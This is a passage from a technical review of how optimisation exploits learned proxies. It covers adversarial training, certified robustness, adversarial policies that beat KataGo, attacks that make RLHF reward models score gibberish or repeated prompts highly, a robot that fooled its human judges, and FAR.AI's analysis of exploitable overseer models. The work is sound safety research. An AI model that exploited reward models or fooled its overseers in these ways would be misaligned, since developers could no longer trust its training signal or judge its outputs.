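An uncertainty estimate must also work on the inputs that the search finds, but this can be a much weaker requirement than accuracy there. A score for an unfamiliar design has to be roughly right, or at least rank the design correctly, whereas an uncertainty estimate only has to be large enough. An overestimate can rule out good designs, but it does not cause a bad choice. The rule "treat everything beyond x = 1 as unknown" is valid whatever the true curve does there. At x = 10, the Gaussian process gave an error bar of only 3 when its prediction was wrong by 60, but that error bar was still large enough to keep a pessimistic search away.

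Detecting what the model does not know becomes almost as hard as making it accurate when the designer wants to use part of the unfamiliar region. An estimate that accepts x = 2 and rejects x = 4 has to reflect how sharply the true curve bends beyond the data, and a designer who knew that could also make better predictions. MOPO's jumping robot shows that an estimate without a guarantee can sometimes guide a search well beyond the data, but the confirmation came from running the policy in the true simulation.

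A warning based on unfamiliarity also misses the model's errors on familiar inputs. In the earlier treatment example, neither distance from the data nor disagreement between fitted lines would have flagged the false peak at t = 1. Distance would also miss adversarial examples that lie very close to real data.

The search can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate, because a score minus an uncertainty penalty is another learned score. In the earlier case where one candidate in 10,000 was badly overscored, suppose a detector catches 99% of those errors. One candidate in a million is then still overscored and unflagged. A random search can try 100 times as many candidates before it is as likely to find such an error, but a search through 10 million candidates would find about ten and choose among them. A search that follows gradients can do worse, since it can look directly for inputs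 with a high score and a low uncertainty estimate.

The designer should test the uncertainty estimate on the search's outputs, not on held-out data. If 90% intervals are valid, about 5 of 50 randomly chosen outputs should have true values outside their intervals, and the chance of more than 10 is less than 1%.

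## Making the model hard to fool

An uncertainty estimate can steer a search away from a model's errors without removing them. Developers can also try to remove the errors through adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that the model gets wrong and train it on those inputs. Most of the evidence about adversarial training comes from image classifiers.

### Training on the worst case

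Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss L(x, y) over examples x with labels y. Adversarial training minimises

average over the data of [max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as moving each pixel by at most a small amount. Each round of training has an inner and an outer step:

1. Hold the weights fixed and look for the change δ that raises the loss most. The usual method takes several gradient steps and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed set.
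2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered input, keeping the original label.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "cat". One clear input equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and has a weight of 1. Another 10,000 faint inputs each equal 0.002 for cats and −0.002 for dogs, with a weight of 0.1. For a cat, the clear input contributes 1 and the faint inputs together contribute 2, for a total of 3. An attacker who can change every input by 0.01 lowers the clear input's contribution by only 0.01 but the faint inputs' contribution by 10, so the cat now scores about −7. Without the faint inputs, it would have scored 0.99 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights on the faint inputs towards zero. This loses some accuracy, because the faint inputs did help to predict the label, like the fragile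 features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

The method assumes that no allowed change alters the right answer. This is reasonable for tiny changes to a photograph, but often not for changes to a DNA sequence. The method also covers only inputs close to the training data. For the line fitted between x = 0 and x = 1, changes of at most 0.1 never reach past x = 1.1.

### Guarantees within a radius

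The inner search may miss the worst change, so a model can look robust only because the attack used in training was weak. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Suppose the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability p > 1/2 across the noisy copies. Moving the image a distance d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers the winning class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if p = 0.99 but only 0.13 if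 p = 0.6.

The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a certified prediction can still be wrong. The radii are also small. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a leading method from 2022 that gave correct, certified answers for 77.8% of photographs at one radius. At three times that radius, the figure fell to 54.6%, although people still could not see the change.

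### Climbing a robust classifier's score

The best evidence that robustness can make a search work comes from image generation. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The inner search for adversarial examples could move each image a distance of at most 3. To generate a picture of a class, they started from a random blur based on the class's average look and took 60 gradient steps towards a higher class score. This produced recognisable, varied pictures.

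On an ordinary classifier, the same kind of search tends to find changes that people cannot see or, as in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, unrecognisable patterns. Researchers who wanted recognisable pictures from these classifiers had to add separate rules or models of what images look like.

The search worked even though the robust classifier labelled only 45% of photographs correctly and the search moved images a distance of up to 40, about 13 times as far as the range over which training had made the classifier robust. This is probably because adversarial training left the classifier relying on visible features, and exaggerating a visible feature of a class still produces something that resembles the class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used a robust classifier's gradients to guide a diffusion model, which generates images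 by gradually removing noise.

The evaluation shows how a second learned model can mislead. The pictures beat those of BigGAN, a leading generator of the time, by 259 to 233 on Inception Score, which another classifier computes. But BigGAN's pictures were much closer to real photographs on a measure of similarity, with a distance of 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, including the one that computes Inception Score.

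Robust features can also be the wrong ones. One classifier, trained adversarially to tell horses from zebras, apparently associated horses with blue sky, so raising the "horse" score of a zebra photograph did not produce a plausible horse. No small change can remove a blue sky, so adversarial training does not penalise a classifier for using it. A reward model that favours long answers could have the same problem.

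Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for the errors that remain in four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an evolutionary search to find images that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. BigGAN generated the images, so they contained object-like shapes rather than noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a total of 1,008 images.

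Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The average of 50% follows from the design, because the two classifiers disagreed on every image and a person could match only one. But one classifier could have matched people much more often than the others, and none did. The better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers tested on the same images, which agreed with individual people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers that better resisted standard attacks did not agree with people more often.

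### Robust accuracy and its cost

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench entries with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust entry for each of three image datasets. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by at most the amount shown.

| Images | Largest change | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier, without attack |
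|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest entries date from 2024, so the leaderboard may omit later progress. Some of the gap in the last two columns comes from differences in architecture. The robust ImageNet entries scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary classifiers of the same architecture.

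These scores measure robustness to one kind of change, which may not help against another. In an example from OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), hardening a classifier against small changes to every pixel at first also helped against a different distortion, but further hardening made the classifier more vulnerable to that distortion.

### Attacks on Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack worked even though Go seems a favourable case for robustness, since the best programs play far better than any human, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and self-play already trains a program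 against an opponent.

The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, with access to its network's outputs but not its weights. It loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then capturing the whole ring, a danger that KataGo misjudges. The adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although KataGo is strongly superhuman at 2,048. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer.

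Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But further training, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved program. The final program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries nearly all the time, but not newly trained ones.
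- They replaced the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, a different architecture. A retrained version of the original adversary beat that too.

The table shows how the new adversaries did at different levels of search.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions | Program gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
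| Added positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The long-ring adversary needed less than 5% of the defended program's training computation. The defences still made attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. But the program did not learn to defend against rings in general. Training on some rings gave it little protection against others, even though to a person they all look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against.

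Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. They suggest that training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

A policy trained against a frozen reward model is like one of the new adversaries, because it can adapt to whatever weaknesses the defence has left. But the comparison probably overstates the danger, because a Go adversary gains only by finding weaknesses, while a policy can also earn more reward by giving better answers.

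### Reward models trained on attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to attack reward models, giving it a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. They attacked three leading reward models and asked people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the target, people judged the answer worse although the target had scored it higher. One target gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

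They then trained new, smaller reward models on the usual comparisons plus about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary answer beat an adversarial one. After two rounds, a newly trained attacker no longer succeeded. Resisting a new attacker is stronger evidence of robustness than resisting an old attack, but every attacker used the same method, which cannot find errors that both reward models share. Adding many more adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar.

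Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality was only slightly higher, and the process took three times as much computation. The method therefore mainly helps developers who cannot measure true value and stop at the peak, because it gives them a much wider margin for error.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether protection against one attack on text carries over to others. In three of the attacks, a search made up to 512 rounds of edits to a rejected answer and succeeded if the reward model then scored it above the preferred answer. In the fourth, the attacker inserted an irrelevant sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. Training penalised the reward model whenever an altered text outscored the original.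 The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Reward model trained against | Simple typos and word changes | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Word swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93% | 95% | 99% | 2.33% |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% |

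Training against swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences, and the reverse was largely true. Training against both worked best overall. Swaps suggested by a language model still nearly always succeeded, but they took more edits (83 on average, up from 49). The experiment counts every reversal as an error, but a long series of plausible word changes might sometimes improve an answer.

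The combination also improved the policies. A separate language model compared answers from policies trained on the hardened and ordinary reward models. It rated the hardened model's policies better 46% of the time and the ordinary model's better 40% to 43% of the time, depending on the KL penalty, and the rest were ties. The difference is small but statistically significant. The policies trained on the hardened model also moved less far from the reference model. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse on held-out comparisons but produced equally good policies, so the benefit did not come only from better accuracy on familiar answers.

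Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and apply the idea of a certified radius to its weights. They use policy gradient training, comparing each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move to put an answer on the other side of that average, which would reverse its effect on the policy:

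radius = |score − group average| / distance between the answer's internal features and the group's average features

They then multiply the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius. Suppose ε is 0.02 and two answers each score 0.5 above average. The first has features at a distance of 5, so its radius is 0.1 and it keeps 80% of its influence. The second has features at a distance of 50, so its radius is 0.01 and the factor is −1, which means training makes that answer less likely. In tests with a gold model, the method had a better win rate than the alternatives in most settings. It needs only one reward model, but it covers only errors that a small change to the final layer could correct, so the radius can't be used to detect when the internal features miss what matters.

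Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a reward model's internal features into two parts and let only one determine the reward. A small adversarial network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever information lets it succeed. They report better policies and less sensitivity to answer length and flattery. It isn't obvious why the adversarial step would remove length from the reward, since length often predicts preferences in the data. A separate penalty on how much information the reward-determining part retains may explain more of the reduced sensitivity to length.

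Hardening a reward model seems to improve quality modestly and let training run safely for longer. Most of the evidence comes from other learned models used as judges, which may share some of the reward models' errors.

### Alignment schemes that rely on helper models

FAR.AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* supports its warning about exploitable helper models by rating five kinds of plan for making advanced AI safe. It rates each on how capable the main system, which the helper trains or checks, would be of exploiting the helper, and on how strongly training or the system's own goals would push it to do so.

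| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which an imitator improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
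| Auditing tools that test or inspect the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but each has a reason. A reward model or overseer supplies the score that training maximises, so training directly rewards any exploit. Imitation rewards only matching the demonstrations, which also limits the system to roughly human ability. In amplification, the copies share the same weaknesses, and one bad answer can spread to every answer that depends on it. An auditing tool normally supplies no training signal, but if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes the audit, they are slowly optimising against the tool.

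The essay also gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world economy), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. A solution might come late because researchers would by then have much more money and AI systems able to do research. The essay cited cryptography as a precedent, where codebreakers kept winning for a long time before designers produced ciphers that have withstood decades of attack. It also argued that the problem might never be solved, because the same advances help attackers.

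Later results support the claim that helpers are exploitable by default. The three Go defences failed against new adversaries, and Bukharin and colleagues broke all three leading reward models they attacked. Bunzel's comparison supports the essay's claim that robustness lowers accuracy in the case of images. The claim looks weaker for reward models, since the combined training by Tamber and colleagues lowered average accuracy on standard benchmarks only from 63.3% to 62.9%, and Bukharin and colleagues saw a slight improvement.

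Models have also continued to get better at resisting small changes to images. The essay cited a leading method with 43% accuracy on ImageNet under changes of up to 4, and the best entry now on the leaderboard reaches 62%. None of this tests the odds directly, because an exploit that lowers an answer's quality is far from a catastrophe. For the same reason, a helper that is still exploitable may be good enough for a limited search, as the longer training runs show.

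FAR.AI preferred to make alignment methods tolerate flawed helpers, much as computer security limits what a compromised program can do instead of relying on every program to be free of bugs. The essay proposed several ways to do this:

- Prevent the main system from querying any helper that its training does not need.
- Use several helpers of very different kinds, so that one of them can raise the alarm if the others fail.
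- Start from imitation and add only a limited amount of optimisation.
- Periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the latest overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same exploit twice, and a large difference between the old and new versions of the system may reveal an exploit.

The last proposal depends on the overseer learning from its mistakes as training continues, and researchers disagree about how well such online feedback works.

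Some evidence supports using varied helpers. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the four robust classifiers matched people about half the time on images that targeted them, but 65% to 72% of the time on images that targeted other classifiers, so many of the errors were specific to one model. Attacks on one of the leading reward models also transferred weakly or not at all to the others, though this was partly because the attacker looked for answers that a second reward model scored low. An attacker with access to every helper could look for answers that fool them all, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed with ensembles that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such answers when the helpers share a bias.

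## Checking against the truth during the search

A designer who can keep measuring true values during a search needs the proxy to be accurate only near the current design, because each new measurement shows whether the last step helped. After many short steps, the search can end far from the original data, even though each prediction only had to be accurate over one short step.

### Trust regions

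Engineers often have a cheap approximate model of a design and a slow, accurate simulation of it. In a trust-region method, they rely on the cheap model only within a certain distance, the radius, of the current design:

1. Find the design within the radius that the model scores highest.
2. Measure its true value.
3. Divide the actual gain by the gain that the model predicted.
4. Move to the new design if this ratio is above a small threshold, such as 0.1. Otherwise stay put.
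5. Double the radius if the ratio is above 0.75, and halve it if the ratio is below 0.25.
6. Refit the model to include the new measurement, then repeat.

The table shows what happens when the designer applies these rules to the straight line 3x + 1/6, starting from x = 1 with a radius of 1, but skips the refitting step. The true value is still 4x − x².

| Current design | Proposed design | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
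|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | Accept, keep the radius at 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.33 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.17 | Reject, halve the radius |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.06 | −0.08 | Reject, halve the radius |

A few measurements keep the search at x = 2, the best design. Without them, a search up to x = 10 had a regret of 64.

Rejecting bad steps prevents losses but does not guarantee progress. If the search had started at x = 3, where the true curve slopes down, following the line would still have meant trying larger values of x. The designer would have rejected every step and stayed at a design worth 3. Refitting solves this, because a quadratic through the measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 is exactly the true curve, which peaks at x = 2.

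Mathematicians have proved that a trust-region search approaches a point where the true slope is zero, under roughly these conditions:

- The true value has an upper limit, and its slope changes at a limited rate.
- Within a radius r of the current design, the model's error in predicting gains is at most a constant times r², and its error in the slope is at most a constant times r. The same constants hold throughout the search.
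- The model's own curvature stays below some limit.
- Each proposed step has at least a fixed fraction of the predicted gain available from moving in the model's steepest direction.
- Measurements are accurate enough to tell a gain from a loss.

Mainly because of the second condition, a small enough step passes the test wherever the slope is not zero. If the slope is g, a short step of length r has a predicted gain of about gr and an error of at most cr², so the ratio of actual to predicted gain differs from 1 by at most about cr/g. For example, the line that touches the curve at x = 1 has a slope of 2, so the predicted gain is 2r. The actual gain is 2r − r², and the ratio is 1 − r/2.

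None of these conditions concerns the model's accuracy outside the radius. However, the search may stop at a minor peak and miss a higher one further away. Unless the simulation supplies slopes directly, estimating the slope for n design variables takes about n + 1 measurements, which is feasible for a wing with 20 variables but not for a language model with billions of weights.

### Why optimism can make sense

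Bayesian optimisation uses measurements to explore as well as to check. The designer fits a model, often a Gaussian process, that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for each candidate. The designer then combines the two into a score and measures the candidate that scores highest. One common score is the prediction plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The designer refits the model with the new measurement and repeats.

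In the ensemble example, the average of the three models (the line, the true curve and the one halfway between) plus one standard deviation is highest at x = 10, where it is 21.9 but the true value is −60. Measuring the true value there rules out the line and the halfway model, so the next candidate is x = 2, the best design. Measuring also limits the harm from errors that all the models share. If all three had been straight lines, the search would still have gone to x = 10, but the designer would have discovered the mistake by measuring there.

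Suppose each candidate's true value lies between a low and a high estimate. An optimistic search chooses the candidate with the highest high estimate. The best candidate is worth at most that estimate, and the chosen candidate is worth at least its own low estimate, so the regret (the difference in value between the two) is at most the width of the *chosen* candidate's error bar. The choice can be bad only if that candidate's value is very uncertain, and measuring it reduces the uncertainty. A pessimistic search chooses the candidate with the highest low estimate, and the bound on its regret depends instead on the best candidate's error bar, which a designer cannot shrink without new measurements.

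Optimism is therefore sensible when a mistake does little harm beyond using up the test that reveals it. A laboratory that makes a dim protein can discard it, but if measuring x = 10 means sending a command to a real vehicle, the −60 is a real loss.

### Retraining reward models as the policy changes

Developers of language models can apply the same idea by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model on them, and training the policy further. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 steps.

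Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but had not disappeared after four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those distances when each round restarted from the original policy. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one.

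Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Better reward models did not reverse the decline, perhaps because long training had left the policy's answers with too little variety. A trust-region method would have rejected the bad step and returned to the previous policy, but this procedure had no test for doing so.

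Developers can also update the reward model much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did so after every 64 comparisons, with a 9-billion-parameter policy. Their method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that had used 200,000 labels on the original policy's answers. They project that their method with a million labels would match the standard one with a billion, but this extrapolates well beyond the data.

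Earlier online methods eventually collapsed in these experiments despite frequent labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy. Since this did not change the reward model, the collapse may have had causes other than exploitation of the reward model.

### Choosing what to compare

The number of labels a developer needs can depend on which answers are compared. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that comparing new answers to those of a weak reference model can take many labels. Suppose the rewards of two new answers are 9 and 8 points above the reference answer's. By the usual formula for preferences, the better answer loses to the reference about 1.2 times in 10,000 comparisons and the other about 3.4 times, so telling them apart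 this way takes tens of thousands of labels. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 labels are enough to detect the difference.

All earlier guarantees for online methods require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Chen and colleagues make this growth polynomial by periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. They also apply optimism to the probability of winning a comparison rather than to the reward.

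Some uncertainty isn't worth reducing, so Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct comparisons towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In their simplified setting, total regret after T comparisons grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where the parameter β > 0 balances reward against movement away from the reference. With β = 1, the average regret per comparison shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adjusts the exploration bonus according to past data, whereas most methods use the same bonus for every task.

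### Updating without new labels

New labels are expensive, so some researchers try to get more from old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a reward model of limited flexibility fits best where its data are densest. If the data come from the original policy, the reward model can be wrong for the current one even with unlimited labels. They therefore retrain it with each comparison weighted by

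(probability of both answers under the current policy) / (probability of both answers under the original policy)

Weighting can correct a model's slope near the edge of the data but adds no information about what lies beyond. The straight line fitted to all the data between x = 0 and x = 1 has a slope of 3. Fitted only to the upper half, it has a slope of 2.5, which is closer to the true slope of 2 at x = 1. But it then predicts a gain of 2.5 from x = 1 to x = 2, where the actual gain is 1.

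The weights also become extreme. If the current policy makes each of two answers 100 times as probable as before, their comparison gets a weight of 10,000. In the paper's error bound, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the largest weight. In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues avoid extreme weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so even a ratio of a million increases a comparison's weight by at most about 1.4%.

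The method still raised the win rate of summaries against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by a gold model. Most of this gain probably comes from moving the anchor of the KL penalty rather than from the weights. Each time the method retrains the reward model, it moves the anchor to the latest policy, much as a trust region moves with the current design. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, moving the anchor alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Simply weakening the original KL penalty did not do as well. Unlike a trust-region method, the method never measures whether a step has increased the true value.

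*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* goes further and uses the reward model's own scores as labels. After each training step, the highest-scoring answer in a group is labelled the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations, and only a small part of it is updated, because retraining the whole model each time would take too much computation. The summarisation win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, but it fell to 66.9% when the researchers updated only the final scoring layer from such labels, without the activations. These labels can't correct a mistake the reward model is confident about, such as overrating apologies, because the apologetic answer would be labelled the winner.

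### Is poor robustness only a shortage of labels?

Commenters on FAR.AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* debated whether fresh labels stop policies from exploiting reward models. One accepted that reward models are exploitable but denied that this makes training on them fail. If a policy finds an exploit, people mark down its bad answers in the next batch, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. The reward model only has to be right about the current policy's answers, not every input, and each batch of labels allows a little more optimisation. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more labels, and the commenter expected larger models to need fewer. The argument requires that the policy cannot fool the people judging its answers.

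Adam Gleave, the essay's author, came to agree that for this kind of training the problem is mostly one of label efficiency. But he thought it could still be severe, for these reasons:

- The number of labels might explode. If people must correct most exploits individually, it could grow exponentially, whereas a model that generalised well from each correction might need only linear growth. In the bad case, developers might as well drop the reward model and train the policy on human judgements directly.
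- Exploitation might outrun labelling. Gleave expected that teaching a model abilities beyond those of people would take far more training than bringing out abilities it already has, and that people could not label quickly enough.
- Reward models are not reliable even around the current policy. The essay notes that they can give high scores to gibberish despite repeated retraining, so developers still need a KL penalty.

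He also asked why correcting exploits as they appear should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which had left models vulnerable.

The evidence on the number of labels mostly favours the commenter. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving from labelling the current policy's answers and choosing comparisons well, without making the reward model robust in general. Chen and colleagues removed exponential growth in labels with the range of rewards, not with the number of exploits, so this is not the explosion Gleave feared. But nobody in these experiments counted the labels needed to remove each exploit. The earlier results on adversarial training are mixed, since Go programs remained open to new attacks while reward models became noticeably harder to exploit.

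Gleave's point about speed is stronger. In the run on legal questions described earlier, accuracy fell sharply within 30 training steps, so corrections would have had to arrive within those steps. Asghari and colleagues received each batch of 64 labels immediately because a model supplied them. If people took a day to label each batch, reaching 20,000 labels would take about 300 days.

The results of Wolf and colleagues partly support both sides on local accuracy. They trained reward models on the latest policy's answers, and overoptimisation still occurred. But the KL penalty was very weak, and the policy moved hundreds of nats between labels. The commenter had claimed only that training works if labels arrive often enough, which these experiments did not test.

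The experiments do show that the timing of labels can matter as much as their number, because a policy that had already overoptimised did not recover when given a better reward model. This supports the essay's proposal to return to an earlier checkpoint after updating the overseer, which Gleave expected to be safer but to need many more labels. In the experiments, restarting from the original policy took no more new labels per round than continuing from the latest one, but it required more computation and limited how far the policy could develop.

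The commenter also suggested that training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, would remove the robustness problem. Gleave suspected this would only hide the problem. Rafailov and colleagues later found overoptimisation in those methods too, which supports Gleave.

The commenter's main claim therefore looks right for a chatbot whose answers people can judge quickly and well. The reward model does not have to be robust everywhere, provided developers take short steps, label often and go back when a step fails. A separate disagreement is whether an exploit can do lasting harm even if people later correct it.

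### When true values are slow, dangerous or wrong

Each step of these methods requires a new measurement. A drug designer who needs a clinical trial to learn the true value may manage only a few steps in a career. Noise slows the search further near a peak, where the remaining gains are small, because detecting a change half as large takes four times as many measurements.

Measuring a candidate can also do the damage the search was supposed to avoid. The trust-region search rejected x = 3 only after someone had tried it. A designer can refuse to test any candidate whose low estimate falls below an acceptable level, but this requires error bars that are valid for untested candidates. Measuring a candidate in a simulation or a sealed laboratory is safer, as long as the results carry over to real use.

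People's judgements can be wrong. The FAR.AI essay mentions a robot that learned to fool the people judging it by only appearing to grasp an object. More labels from the same people would have rewarded the trick more consistently. The experiments by Wolf, Asghari and Ackermann and their colleagues could not detect this failure, because the model that supplied the labels also judged the results, so any answer that fooled it counted as good.

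Gleave raised this problem for tasks too complex for people to judge unaided. He thought a helper model might learn to answer "I don't know" when a person could not judge, including on inputs designed to fool it. Those cases would then go to a method in which AI systems assist the person. Recognising such inputs is difficult, though possibly easier than judging them correctly.

A trust region does not protect against a faulty measurement either. Suppose the designer's instrument had the same error as the line, so that it read 3x + 1/6 at every x. The predicted and measured gains would then match exactly, the radius would keep doubling, and the search would reach x = 10.

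## Building agents that do not search for high scores

Limiting a search, making its proxy more robust and checking its results apply only to systems that search for high scores. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers need an extremely robust proxy because they build agents that search this way, and that they should build agents that don't.

### Wanting the grade or wanting what it measures

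Turner criticises designs with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Suppose the designer wants diamonds. The grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the actor's only aim is to get the highest grade. If a strange plan would make the grader predict an absurdly large number, that plan serves the actor's aim better than any plan for making real diamonds, so a capable actor will look for it. The actor doesn't have to tamper with any equipment to do this, since the grader may be just a formula or the actor's own model of what a certain person would say about the plan.

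Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. In one version, the child cares only about doing what she would *rate* as hard work and good behaviour, while in the other he cares about working hard and behaving well. At first both children act alike. As the first child grows cleverer, his model of his mother starts to rate plans more highly if they keep him near the gym teacher, because she has a crush on the teacher. He spends more time there and less on his work. Eventually he finds a pattern of scribbles that his model of her would rate at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child has no reason to look for such scribbles, since they would not help him work hard.

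Any agent that compares options suffers somewhat from the optimiser's curse. A researcher choosing among three projects may underrate one because of a bad mood, but this is rarely disastrous. But an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest grade selects for the grader's worst error. Turner thinks a simple goal, such as planting flowers, would not help, because its grader could be exploited too. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

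The argument does not rule out using a grader in training. A designer might reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond. The reward changes the agent's network so that whatever led it to the diamond becomes more likely, and the agent may end up pursuing diamonds rather than rewards. The argument also allows an agent to compare plans by a score. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have a good day, not to maximise his own estimate of fun. Turner objects only to agents whose main or only aim is to raise the grade.

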